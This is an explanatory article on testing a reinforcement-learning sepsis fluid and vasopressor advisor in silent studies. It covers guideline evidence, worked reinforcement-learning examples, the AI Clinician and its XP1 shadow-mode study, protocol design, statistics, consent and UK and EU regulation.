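# Testing a reinforcement-learning sepsis treatment advisor alongside physicians without changing care

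## Sepsis dosing, the learned advisor and the stages of testing

A sepsis treatment advisor is software that reads a patient's hospital record and recommends how much intravenous fluid, and how much of a drug that raises blood pressure, to give over the next few hours. Some advisors learn their dosing rule from the records of past patients by reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program searches for the sequence of choices that leads to the best eventual result. Such a rule may score well on old records and still give bad advice about current patients.

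A silent study, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, lets investigators learn more about the advisor before anyone acts on its advice. The advisor runs on current patients, and a computer stores its recommendations without showing them to the treating physicians. Investigators then compare the stored recommendations with the care the patients received. This comparison is difficult in sepsis because nobody knows for certain whether the advice or the care was right.

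### Sepsis, fluids and vasopressors

The current international guideline for adults, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), defines sepsis as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection. It reports about 49 million cases and 13 million sepsis-related deaths each year. Septic shock is the subset in which the circulation fails and the risk of death rises. *Evolution of Sepsis Management in the Emergency Department* gives the usual working definition, which is that the patient, despite adequate fluid, both needs drugs to keep mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) at 65 mmHg or more and has a blood lactate that stays above 2 mmol/L. Lactate tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen. Mortality in septic shock often exceeds 40%.

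In septic shock the blood vessels widen and leak, so blood pressure drops and the organs get too little blood. Intravenous fluid refills the circulation, and vasopressors raise blood pressure, mostly by narrowing the vessels. Too much of either treatment can cause harm. Prescott and colleagues link fluid overload to longer mechanical ventilation, worsening kidney injury and higher mortality. They also cite a trial in which a higher blood pressure target, reached with more vasopressor, led to more atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder.

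Researchers grade organ failure with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. It scores each of six organ systems (brain, lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys and blood clotting) from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 24. A rise of two points or more in a patient with a suspected or confirmed infection counts as sepsis. The score dates from 1996, and Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025), in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, note that its designers meant it to describe organ dysfunction, not to predict death. A revision, SOFA-2, appeared in October 2025 with new thresholds and a longer list of organ-support treatments. Lobo and colleagues advise researchers to calculate both versions during the changeover, which matters for an advisor whose training records contain only the old one. The circulation score can mislead because it depends partly on vasopressor dose, so it can rise because a physician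 gave more of the drug.

### Why the right dose is uncertain

For a patient in septic shock, or one whose organs are short of blood because of sepsis, Prescott and colleagues suggest at least 30 mL of crystalloid (a salt solution) per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours. That is 2.1 litres for someone who weighs 70 kg. The recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence, since no prospective study has compared different starting volumes. The guideline cites an observational study of 612 American hospitals, in which patients who got a moderate volume (about 4 litres) died less often than those who got about 1.6 or about 6.1 litres. But physicians chose those volumes, and the three groups may have differed before they received any fluid. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, which co-sponsors the guideline, suggests *up to* 30 mL/kg in a separate guideline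 of its own, making 30 mL/kg the maximum rather than the minimum.

It is also unclear how much more fluid to give after the first litres. Four randomised trials compared a restrictive with a liberal approach in 3,320 patients who still had too little blood flow after initial fluid. The pooled risk ratio for death was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.10), so the panel suggests either approach, depending on the patient and the hospital. An average effect of zero could mean that the choice hardly matters to anyone, or that it helps some patients and harms others about equally. An advisor that tailors doses to the individual could be useful only in the second case.

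Guidance on vasopressors is firmer about which drug to use than about when to start it. The web edition of the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommends norepinephrine first. On timing, the panel suggests giving fluid first and adding a vasopressor if low pressure persists, based on very low-certainty evidence. Two small trials favoured an early start, but a larger one, CLOVERS, found no difference in deaths at 90 days. Five more trials were under way when the panel wrote. The initial pressure target is 65 mmHg, or 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 and over. Staff can use this target to decide when to turn the norepinephrine up or down, but it doesn't specify how much of the pressure should come from fluid and how much from the drug. The advisor tries to answer that question.

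### One patient, two decision points

A hypothetical 58-year-old woman weighing 70 kg has pneumonia and septic shock, and has already received 2.1 litres of fluid. At 08:00 her mean arterial pressure is 58 mmHg and her lactate is 4 mmol/L. These values and everything else in her record at that moment make up her *state*. 08:00 is a *decision point*, a time when the advisor issues a recommendation that someone can later compare with what was done. The *action* is the pair of fluid and vasopressor doses for the next four hours. Her physicians give 600 mL of fluid and no vasopressor.

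By noon she is in a new state. Her pressure is 61 and her lactate 3.2, but she needs more oxygen. This time the physicians give only 100 mL of fluid and start norepinephrine at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute. She recovers and is alive 90 days later.

The *reward* is a number that scores the result. Suppose it is +100 for survival, −100 for death and 0 otherwise, so the small improvement at noon earns no points. A discount factor, γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Her return, the discounted sum of rewards, is then 100 counted from noon and 0.99 × 100 = 99 counted from 08:00.

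One patient's return depends on luck as well as treatment, so the program works with averages. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to each state. The *value* of a state is the average return expected from it if care follows a given policy. If 80 of every 100 patients in the noon state survive under that policy, and the reward arrives at the next step, the value is 0.80 × 100 − 0.20 × 100 = 60; with even odds of survival, it would be 0.

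Values for earlier decisions follow by working backwards:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, R(s′) is any reward on arrival and V(s′) is the value of that next state. The sum runs over all possible next states. Suppose that among stored patients in the same state as she was at 08:00, fluid alone led to the noon state (value 60) in 70% of cases and to a worse state (value 0) in 30%. Fluid alone then has a value of 0.99 × (0.70 × 60 + 0.30 × 0), or 41.6. If fluid with a little norepinephrine led to the better state in 80% of cases, its value is 47.5, so the program will recommend the combination.

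The physicians' pattern of treatment is called the *behaviour policy* because it produced the data. The advisor's rule is the *target policy*, the one being evaluated. Learning from stored records is called *offline* reinforcement learning. The alternative is for the program to try out actions on patients and observe what happens. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) regard the risks to patients as unjustifiable outside a formal trial.

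The example shows two difficulties. Physicians chose which patients got each treatment, perhaps for reasons that were never recorded, so the gap between 70% and 80% may reflect differences between the patients more than the effect of the norepinephrine. The second difficulty is particular to running the advisor silently. At 08:00 the advisor recommends the combination and the physicians give fluid alone, so its noon recommendation is for a patient whose condition results from the physicians' choice. A silent study records the advisor's recommendation at every decision point, but it never shows the second step of the advisor's own plan.

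### The AI Clinician of 2018

In 2018 a team led from Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, an advisor for fluid and vasopressor doses. Many later studies followed its design. The team trained it on 80% of 17,083 intensive-care admissions with sepsis at one Boston teaching hospital, used the other 20% to choose between versions, and tested the chosen version on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units.

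From each record they took 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and earlier illnesses, over a window of up to 72 hours around the start of sepsis. They divided the window into four-hour steps, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar snapshots of patients into 750 states. The actions were the 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The lowest level of each was no dose, and the other four divided the doses physicians had used into quarters. The top fluid level began at about 530 mL per four hours, so 600 mL and 3 litres counted as the same fluid level. The reward was the one in the example above, +100 if the patient was alive at 90 days and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99.

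The program then counted how often each action in each state led to each next state, and solved for the policy with the highest value. The team dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the program would only recommend treatments that physicians had used reasonably often. They built 500 versions from different clusterings and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound.

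They used off-policy evaluation to judge a policy that nobody had followed. This method estimates the results of the target policy from data that the behaviour policy produced. Their version gave more weight to patients whose care resembled the advice. In the test data, the estimated median value was 56.9 for the physicians' policy and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's, on the scale from −100 to +100. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than physicians gave. Patients were on a vasopressor 17% of the time and would have been on one 30% of the time under its advice. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones, but critics soon disputed this finding.

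The team also reported that the vasopressor dose given matched the advice, within a narrow tolerance, 58% of the time. If patients went without a vasopressor 83% of the time and the advice was to give none 70% of the time, both were "none" at least 53% of the time. Agreement about an actual dose can therefore account for at most five percentage points of the 58%.

These results came from stored data, and the developers called for prospective tests. They also acknowledged that the program had used some laboratory values as of the time of the blood draw, before a physician could have seen them. The AI Clinician later went through a silent study. Its four-hour step became standard in sepsis research, but Frost and colleagues have since found in a simulation of insulin dosing that such steps can make a policy worse while raising its estimated value.

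### The stages of testing

Several kinds of test lie between a good score on old records and routine use. They differ mainly in whether the advice can affect a patient's care.

| Stage | What happens | Can the advice change a patient's care? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Analysts apply the advisor to stored records | No |
| Silent study | The advisor runs on current patients; treating physicians do not see its output | No |
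| Simulation | Physicians work through mock cases with the advice on screen | No |
| Displayed pilot | A few bedside physicians see the advice and remain free to reject it | Yes |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients or units get care with the advice, and investigators compare outcomes | Yes |
| Monitoring | After adoption, the hospital tracks advice, rejections and outcomes | Yes |

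*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), a narrative review, divides the evidence for such systems more finely, into six rungs. The ladder is one author's proposal, not a regulatory requirement, but it is useful because it shows how much to check before any live patient is involved. The lowest rung, formulation, concerns whether the states, actions and reward make clinical sense. Identification concerns whether the historical data can support the comparison at all, and estimation concerns whether the policy seems to improve outcomes. Stress testing then varies the assumptions to see whether the result holds. These four rungs would fall largely under "retrospective test" in the table. The last two are prospective study and lifecycle monitoring. Higher rungs depend on the lower ones and do not replace them, so a smooth silent study cannot make up for a badly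 chosen reward.

Zhao's order differs from the table's in one place. Within the prospective rung, Zhao puts replay and simulation first, followed by validation at other sites, silent deployment, limited decision support and controlled evaluation. Part of the difference arises because "simulation" can mean either a computer model of patients or a rehearsal with physicians. A computer model needs no hospital, so it can sensibly come before silent deployment. A rehearsal benefits from coming afterward, because the investigators can then use real recommendations, including the alarming ones.

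The ladder also puts silent trials and controlled rollout on the same rung. That grouping is loose for a drug-dosing advisor because, although both are prospective, the advice can affect a patient's treatment only in a rollout. This matters because, as Zhao notes, physicians may accept, modify, delay or ignore a recommendation, so a joint policy of human and machine determines the treatment. Researchers cannot observe that joint policy in a silent trial. Readers therefore learn little from the phrase "prospectively evaluated" unless they also know whether anyone saw the advisor's recommendations.

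Few systems reach a prospective human trial. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning from 2016 to 2026 and found three that included one. Two more used a simulated environment, and the other 45 used only historical data. The review's supplementary table lists the three trials. Gao and colleagues (2023) tested controllers for Parkinson's disease that adjust deep brain stimulation, which delivers electrical pulses from an implanted device. Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a proof-of-concept trial of glucose control in type 2 diabetes. Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot feasibility study of a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate removal.

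None of the three concerned sepsis, although 14 of the 50 titles name sepsis or septic shock. The table lists all 14, including the AI Clinician paper, as "retrospective evaluation only". It classifies papers rather than systems, so the AI Clinician's later silent study does not appear in it. That study would not have added to the count of human trials anyway if, as in any silent study, the treating physicians never saw the advice.

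## How a silent study is set up

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) defines silent evaluation as testing a model prospectively in its intended clinical setting without affecting patient care or the institution's operations. Researchers differ on how current the data must be, which matters for the AI Clinician's silent study. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that runs in real time. Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI* web page, from an international group developing guidance for these studies, also allows "near-live" data.

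### Silent running and replay

Hiding the advice from treating physicians is not enough to make a study silent, because they don't see it in a retrospective test either. HDR UK, the national institute for health data research, lists a project in which the AI Clinician's developers planned to run it on stored records from Imperial's hospitals. This is a replay, because the treatments and their results were already on file. The developers wanted to check whether past patients had done better when their dose matched the one it would have recommended, and to retrain it on British data.

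Replaying a patient's record can give the advisor results that it would not yet have had on the ward. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 07:40 and the laboratory reports the lactate at 08:30. An analyst who replays the record later may find the result filed under 07:40 and feed it into the 08:00 recommendation. An advisor running live at 08:00 would have to use an older lactate or none.

In a replay, analysts can also adjust the software, rerun it on the same patients and keep the version that looks best. In a real-time silent study, the computer stores each recommendation before anyone knows how the patient will fare. If the data connection fails when an hourly recommendation is due, that recommendation is permanently missing.

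Kwong and colleagues' model performed much worse in a silent trial than on stored images. The model uses ultrasound images from children with a swollen kidney to predict which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one, was 0.90 on held-out stored images. In the silent trial, which ran from August to December 2020 and included 523 new observations from 150 patients, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. At the chosen cut-off the model labelled nearly every kidney as obstructed, so its sensitivity, the share of obstructed kidneys it identified, was a misleading 100%.

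The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main problem was that the stored images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. By then they had used the silent trial's data to fix the model, so those data could no longer serve as an independent test. They retrained the model on both sets and ran a second silent trial on 202 patients, where the AUROC was about 0.91.

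A sepsis advisor could fail for equally mundane reasons, but its investigators would have more trouble detecting the failure. Kwong's team could check each prediction against whether the child later had surgery, though this was an imperfect standard because surgeons and families differ over when to operate. The patient record contains no comparable outcome for checking a recommended dose.

### Current practice and guidance

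Tikhomirov and colleagues searched three databases for silent evaluations published from 2015 to 2025 and included 75 of the 891 articles they found. Definitions of a silent evaluation, reasons for running one and reporting varied widely across the studies. Most included technical measures such as the AUROC. Far fewer compared the model's output with what clinicians on site had established about the same patients, and those comparisons varied in thoroughness. There was also relatively little information about the people involved, such as consultation with patients and staff or how users would work with the software.

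These gaps make a sepsis study harder to plan. The common measures work only if someone eventually learns the right answer for each case, so a team testing a dosing advisor cannot simply copy the usual silent trial. The review covers only what researchers published, and some may have done checks that they didn't report.

No formal guidelines for silent trials existed when Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) appeared in February, and none have been finished since. The Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), led by the bioethicist Melissa McCradden, is working on standards that it plans to produce by international consensus. McCradden would like silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. Drawing on her time at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, where Kwong's team also worked, she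 calls the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard" and regards it as a way to weed out failing software before a hospital spends more on it.

CANAIRI prefers the term "translational trial" because it wants investigators to study staff workflow, law, ethics, cost and public acceptance as well as accuracy. Intensive care researchers are taking up the idea, and the University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026) describes joint work with McCradden on such trials. Some of these topics can be examined during a silent study. While the clinical team remained blind to the predictions, Kwong and colleagues sent families a questionnaire and timed how long the software took to return a result.

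Until CANAIRI finishes, investigators can borrow from checklists for later stages. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, summarises two. SPIRIT-AI adds 15 items to the standard checklist for trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI adds 14 to the one for trial reports. The added items cover the software version, the handling of input data and the analysis of errors, which apply equally to a silent study.

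### AI Clinician XP1

Imperial College London registered the AI Clinician's silent study, XP1, in March 2022 as NCT05287477. The registry entry, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, describes an observational study in "shadow mode" at Imperial College Healthcare and University College London Hospitals, two NHS trusts (the public bodies that run English hospitals). Running the study there tested whether the advisor would work outside the setting its training data came from. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* notes that those data came from Boston and dated from 2001 to 2012.

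XP1 had a target of 15 participants, including both patients and the doctors who would judge the advice, but the entry does not give the number of each. Patients had to be adults in intensive care with likely or confirmed sepsis and a stay of more than 24 hours. The investigators excluded patients who were not to receive full active treatment, were unlikely to survive 24 hours or had opted out of research use of their data. They also excluded planned surgical admissions, because these patients often receive antibiotics as a precaution, which software could misclassify as treatment of an infection.

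The evaluators were off-duty senior registrars, intensive-care fellows and consultants. Each would first propose a dose, then see the advisor's dose and propose again. This order provides an independent opinion to compare with the advice and shows how much the advice influences an experienced doctor, at no risk to the patient.

Imperial registered five primary outcomes, each over 18 months, and no secondary ones.

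| Registered outcome | What the investigators planned to record |
|---|---|
| Data availability | Percentage of essential and optional data fields available around the clock |
| Patients' data | Age, gender and main diagnosis; hourly SOFA score; deaths in intensive care and in hospital |
| Treatment given | Fluid in millilitres per hour; vasopressor in micrograms per kilogram per minute, converted to an equivalent dose of norepinephrine |
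| Evaluators' data | Seniority; proposed doses before and after seeing the advice; a rating of the advice on five levels from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high" |
| System availability | Delays in producing a recommendation; number and nature of technical faults |

The plan for the evaluators' data was to report the median difference between their doses and the advisor's, and the share of recommendations at each rating level.

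Two of the five outcomes concern whether the software works at all, which is a sensible priority for a first live study. Deaths are another outcome, but they could not show whether the advice was good, because the patients' physicians chose the treatment. The death rate would also be imprecise. If all 15 participants were patients and six died, it would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 68%. A larger study would narrow that interval, but the deaths would still not test the advice. The entry gives no threshold for any outcome, such as a share of "certainly too high" ratings that would prevent the next stage.

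It is less clear whether XP1 ran in real time. The 2022 entry describes a tool that can process hospital records "in real-time", to be tested in shadow mode after simulation studies, and the system outcomes above make most sense for software that runs continuously. But Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, the registry entry for the follow-up study with visible advice, describes XP1 as running on "pseudonymised batches of patient data presented to off-duty ICU clinicians". In such a design, staff extract the records of several patients, replace the names with codes and run the advisor on the extract.

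The two accounts are compatible if "real-time" described the tool the team was building and the batches were how they first tested it. The XP2 entry supports this reading, since it describes XP1 as having helped the team develop software to connect to live records. Batches still allow a comparison of doses in current British patients, and the codes make it less likely that an evaluator will recognise someone on the ward. But batches are a poor test of delays, because they can show which values were missing at 08:00 only if the extract preserves the time each value reached the record. XP1 was therefore silent in that treating physicians did not see the advice, but its entries do not establish that the advisor kept up with care as it happened.

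Imperial appears to have published no results from XP1. As of December 2026, neither PubMed nor the available copies of the registry entry show any. The copy at Syfrah (2022), a trial-listing site, gives a start date of 24 March 2022 and a planned end of 31 August 2024. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1*, a summary for the UK's Health Research Authority, records a favourable ethics opinion and a planned duration of only about 19 months. When the registry entry was last updated, in October 2023, Imperial's site was recruiting and University College London's had not begun. The study's status is now listed as "unknown".

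According to the XP2 entry, the investigators "tested the safety" of the advisor in XP1. Imperial College London last updated that entry in February 2023, 18 months before XP1 was due to finish and before the second site had opened. The entry is evidence that some testing took place, but it gives no patient numbers or safety findings, so for now XP1 is useful only as an example of study design.

### Writing the protocol

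A hypothetical silent study enrolls 400 patients with sepsis. The advisor issues a recommendation every four hours for 72 hours, which makes 18 decisions per patient and 7,200 in total. This total assumes that every patient stays in intensive care for the full 72 hours. In a real study, deaths and discharges would reduce it. The investigators make nine choices before the first patient enters.

| Choice | Entry in the hypothetical protocol |
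|---|---|
| Question | How reliably does the advisor produce recommendations, how do its doses compare with physicians' doses, and how often is its advice hazardous? |
| Eligible patients | Adults in intensive care with sepsis, receiving full active treatment, who have not opted out |
| Start of follow-up | When the live record first meets the definition of sepsis in intensive care |
| Decision points | Hour 0, then every four hours up to hour 68 |
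| Software version | One locked version of the model, its data-processing code and its settings |
| Comparator | Doses given in the next four hours; for a random sample, doses proposed by off-duty physicians |
| Outcomes | Missing or late recommendations, differences in dose, hazardous recommendations |
| Analysis plan | Signed and dated before the first patient, with allowance for repeated decisions in the same patient |
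| Moving on or stopping | A usable recommendation within five minutes at 95% of decision points, overall and at hour 0; a fixed limit on hazardous recommendations |

**Question.** All three parts of the question concern the advisor's output. The study cannot directly answer the more interesting question of whether the advisor would save lives, because no patient receives care under the advisor's policy. A team that makes mortality its main question will be tempted to attribute the outcomes of the physicians' care to the advisor.

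**Eligible patients.** Staff must be able to apply the entry rules with what they know at the time. They can't apply XP1's requirement of a stay longer than 24 hours, because nobody knows at hour 0 who will still be there the next day. Investigators could apply it afterwards, but they would then discard patients who died or recovered quickly, along with all the advice issued for them. XP2's entry rules don't include this requirement. Kwong and colleagues also advise choosing a clinical team that sees enough patients. If the hypothetical units admit five eligible patients a week, recruitment will take 80 weeks.

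**Start of follow-up.** The AI Clinician's developers could use a window around the start of sepsis because they had each patient's complete record. A live advisor cannot start until the record shows that the patient has sepsis, which may be hours after the illness began. If investigators later move the start of follow-up back to the estimated onset, they will count decision points at which the advisor could not have run.

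The advisor makes a recommendation every four hours, as in the AI Clinician's design, though Frost and colleagues have questioned such steps. Physicians also change treatment between recommendations. If a patient's pressure drops at 08:20 and the physicians start norepinephrine at 08:25, they will seem to disagree with an 08:00 recommendation of no vasopressor, though they were responding to a later change. The investigators therefore need to store the exact time of every dose change. They could instead run the advisor whenever a new result arrives, but the sickest patients, who have the most blood tests, would then contribute the most decisions.

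**Software version.** *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of drug-selection software for a heart rhythm disorder, calls for a "locked model" before silent evaluation. The lock has to cover the data-preparation code too, because changing the file format was enough to fix Kwong's model. Suppose the hypothetical team finds and corrects a unit-conversion error after 150 patients. The first 2,700 decisions then belong to the old version, and only the remaining 4,500 can test the new one. The team may rerun the corrected software on the first 150 patients, but that would be a replay of past cases.

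The advisor's recommendations can be compared with the doses patients received or with the judgments of off-duty evaluators. The doses reflect everything the treating physicians saw at the bedside, including things nobody recorded. Evaluators see only the record, as the advisor does, but they can explain their answers, and several can judge the same case. At five minutes per decision, one evaluator would need 600 hours to review all 7,200 decisions, but only about 33 hours to review one from each of the 400 patients. Those decisions should be chosen at random because a set of alarming cases, though instructive, cannot show how often alarming cases occur. Evaluators should not be caring for any patient in the study, because they could then bring the advice to the bedside.

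**Outcomes.** The antiarrhythmic review lists measures for a silent evaluation, including missing data, delay, performance in subgroups and the number of "unsupported patients", those unlike any in the training data. *AI as an intervention*, a 2025 paper on judging medical AI by its effect on patients, suggests adding an early outcome that correlates with the one that matters. In sepsis that might be lactate six hours later. This outcome works well for testing software that predicts lactate, but it cannot directly show whether an advisor's recommended dose was better, because it reflects the dose the physicians chose. A *hazardous recommendation* is one that meets a definition of danger written before the study began. Without that definition, reviewers who know that a patient died may judge the advice more harshly.

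**Analysis plan.** The 7,200 decisions do not carry as much information as 7,200 separate patients would. A patient who puzzles the advisor at 08:00 will probably puzzle it again at noon. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that they treated repeated scans of the same child as independent. A standard correction divides the number of decisions by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of decisions per patient and ρ measures how alike one patient's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than decisions from different patients) to 1 (identical). With m = 18 and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the divisor is 6.1, so the 7,200 decisions are worth about 1,180 independent ones. If the advisor agreed with physicians half the time, the margin of error would be about 2.9 percentage points, against 1.2 for an analyst who ignored the repetition. At ρ = 1 the study would hold only 400 decisions' worth of information. Adding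 patients therefore usually helps more than adding decision points.

The investigators should set the passing threshold before they see any results, and apply it both overall and to the hours that matter most. Suppose the advisor delivers a usable recommendation on time at 6,900 of the 7,200 decision points, or 95.8%, which passes overall. If 200 of the 300 failures fall at hour 0, before the first laboratory results arrive, half of the 400 patients had no usable recommendation on time for their first decision. The advisor must then be repaired under the protocol's separate rule for hour 0. A repaired version must be tested on new patients, as in Kwong's second silent trial. The team should also pause the study if the advice becomes visible to treating physicians, since care may then no longer be independent of it, or if a data fault makes the stored recommendations meaningless.

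## Consent, approval and the duty to act on a warning

Patients in a silent study should receive the care they would have received without it. Ethics committees rely on this when they let investigators include patients without their consent. Analysts rely on it too, because they treat the physicians' doses as independent of the advice.

### Keeping care unaltered

While Kwong and colleagues tested their kidney software, the clinical team treated children as usual, and a separate research team recorded the predictions and later collected the decisions about surgery. A sepsis study needs the same separation day and night, in a unit where many people open each patient's record. The safest arrangement is to store the recommendations in a separate database that treating staff cannot open, and to turn off every alert, email and test screen.

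The study should also add no tests or charting. Suppose a research nurse notices that the advisor has no recent lactate result and asks the ward to send a sample. The result goes into the record, where the physicians may act on it. The request also makes the advisor look better than it would in routine use, when that result would be missing. Investigators can check for this by comparing the number of lactate tests per patient per day before and during the study.

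Evaluators who remember the advisor's doses may also change how they treat their own patients. XP1's evaluators were off duty when they saw the doses, but its registry entry does not bar them from working on the units under study. An evaluator might review 30 cases on Monday and notice that the advisor tends to start norepinephrine early. On duty on Tuesday, she might start it a little earlier than she used to, even though she has seen no advice about her own patients. Concordance, the agreement between recommended and given treatment, would then rise, and the analysts would mistake her imitation for independent agreement.

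Using evaluators from another hospital would remove the problem. If the team has to use local ones, an access log should record who opened each recommendation and when, so that the team can check the names against the duty rota. The log will show if a physician looked up her own patient, but not if an evaluator's treatment decisions were influenced by a pattern she remembered from the recommendations. To look for that influence, the team can run the advisor for half the study before any evaluator sees its advice, then compare shifts led by future evaluators with other shifts.

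Suppose concordance rises from 50% to 58% on evaluators' shifts and from 50% to 51% on the others. The extra rise of 7 percentage points suggests a leak. If evaluators led a quarter of the 7,200 decisions in the hypothetical study, the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points, even if every decision is treated as independent. Accounting for repeated decisions in the same patient would widen the margin, perhaps to 7 points or more, in which case the difference could be due to chance. A small leak could therefore go unnoticed, so preventing leaks is better than relying on detecting them.

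### Whether to ask or tell patients

A research ethics committee in Hampshire gave XP1 a favourable opinion on 25 January 2022, after requesting further information, according to Imperial College London's summary for the Health Research Authority (HRA). Imperial's registry entry states that "No patient consent is required". It excludes anyone who "declined participation", but patients who are not asked can decline only if they have already used the NHS opt-out from research. That opt-out covers health data in general, so patients who have not used it may never have heard of the advisor. The follow-up study, XP2, uses the same opt-out although bedside doctors will see the advice, and Imperial's entry for it does not mention patient consent.

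The case for waiving consent rests on low risk and practicality. *Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses From Radiology Impressions Using GPT-4o* tested a language model on radiology reports. An American hospital's review board approved the study and waived consent because the research involved no more than minimal risk, could not practically go ahead without the waiver and would not harm patients' rights or welfare. The board also required that patients receive further information when appropriate.

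The practical argument is stronger in sepsis, because many patients are confused or sedated when the first doses matter most. Limiting the study to patients who can consent would also give a misleading result. Suppose 100 of the 400 hypothetical patients are too ill to consent and no relative is available in time. If 4% of the advice for them is hazardous, against 1% for everyone else, the overall rate is 1.75%, but a study that left them out would report 1%.

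There are reasons to tell patients about the study even without evidence that it could hurt them. *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* warns that when consent is waived, patients can unknowingly take part in trials that affect their care. It proposes that patients at least be told whenever a trial may influence clinical decisions. That condition covers a study whose staff may act on an alarm, but not a strictly silent one. Using a questionnaire, Kwong and colleagues found a gap in patients' knowledge of how the software would be used in their care.

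Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, rejects a general duty to tell patients about such systems. He suggests that mandatory disclosure could harm patients by helping others avoid accountability for misuse. His argument concerns software that clinicians use in treatment, so it has less force here, where the advice is not supposed to contribute to treatment. Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues (2025), in *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*, also think that patients often need not be told, but they require specific consent when patient data go to a third party. It may therefore matter more to patients whether the advisor runs on the hospital's own computers or a company's servers than whether its output is hidden.

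Investigators can still inform people about the study when consent is waived. Notices on the unit, a web page and a leaflet for patients who recover would cost little, and each can explain how to withdraw. None of them would reveal the advisor's recommendations to the physicians.

### Rules in the UK, the EU and the US

Rules on research ethics, data protection and medical devices can all apply to a silent study, and approval under one set does not establish compliance with the others.

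**United Kingdom.** The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Step 6*, official guidance for developers in England, classes a clinical investigation of a device as research. Investigators need approval from a research ethics committee if the device lacks a UKCA or CE mark, which would allow its sale. UK data-protection law lets public bodies process health data for research without relying on consent, but the common-law duty of confidentiality is separate. The service explains that investigators who process confidential records without consent must therefore also apply to the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which advises the Health Research Authority on these applications.

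The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides whether a study needs its agreement as a clinical investigation. Under its guidance, *Determining if a clinical investigations is required* (30 March 2026), software intended to influence a dose is most likely a device, and it has a medical purpose even in a study that only compares its output with clinicians' decisions and never acts on it. This closely describes a silent study, but the same guidance exempts software studies that use existing patient data, involve no interaction with patients and do not inform their management.

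A replay of old records clearly fits the exemption, and XP1's batches might. A live study is harder to place because its data come from patients who are still in hospital, although each value is already in the record when the advisor reads it. Hardian Health, a consultancy that prepares applications to the MHRA, says in *Do I need to notify the MHRA about my clinical investigation?* that use within a live clinical workflow is very likely to require notice. It puts the notice period at 60 days or more and the usual fee at £15,309. Northern Ireland has separate rules, and the MHRA's *Clinical investigations in Northern Ireland* gives a period of up to 65 days.

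A team can send the MHRA its protocol and its own reading of the flow chart, and should get an answer before the first patient enters. In the MHRA's view, data from an exempt study cannot support an application for a UKCA mark, so a team that wrongly assumes it is exempt may have to repeat the work. XP1's approval is a poor precedent because it is older than this guidance, which first appeared in August 2025. The MHRA (2025) widened its definition of a clinical investigation that November.

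More changes are likely. In its *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026), the HRA promises clearer rules by 2028 on when evaluating AI counts as research. The HRA (2026) had asked the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare for clarity on the same question. The commission (2026) published recommendations for a new framework on 10 September 2026, with a government response to follow. On 9 September, the Department of Health and Social Care outlined changes to device legislation in its *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet. Separate draft regulations would bring Great Britain's device law closer to the EU's, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK Medical Devices Reform*.

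The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, defines a clinical investigation as a systematic investigation that involves human subjects and assesses a device's safety or performance, and a subject as someone who takes part in a clinical investigation. These definitions are circular, so they don't settle whether a patient becomes a subject when software reads her record.

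The consent rules depend on whether the study is a clinical investigation. If it is, the EU device regulation requires informed consent from the patient or a legal representative. An exception lets investigators enrol emergency patients first and seek consent later, but only if taking part could directly benefit the patient, which it cannot when the advice is hidden. If the study is not a clinical investigation, national research law and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) govern it. The GDPR, in force since May 2018, allows research on health data without consent where EU or national law provides for it, so the requirements can differ between countries. It is also uncertain how the AI Act of 2024 applies, because it exempts research and testing before a product enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The European Commission proposed revising the device regulation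 in December 2025, so a team should check which version is in force.

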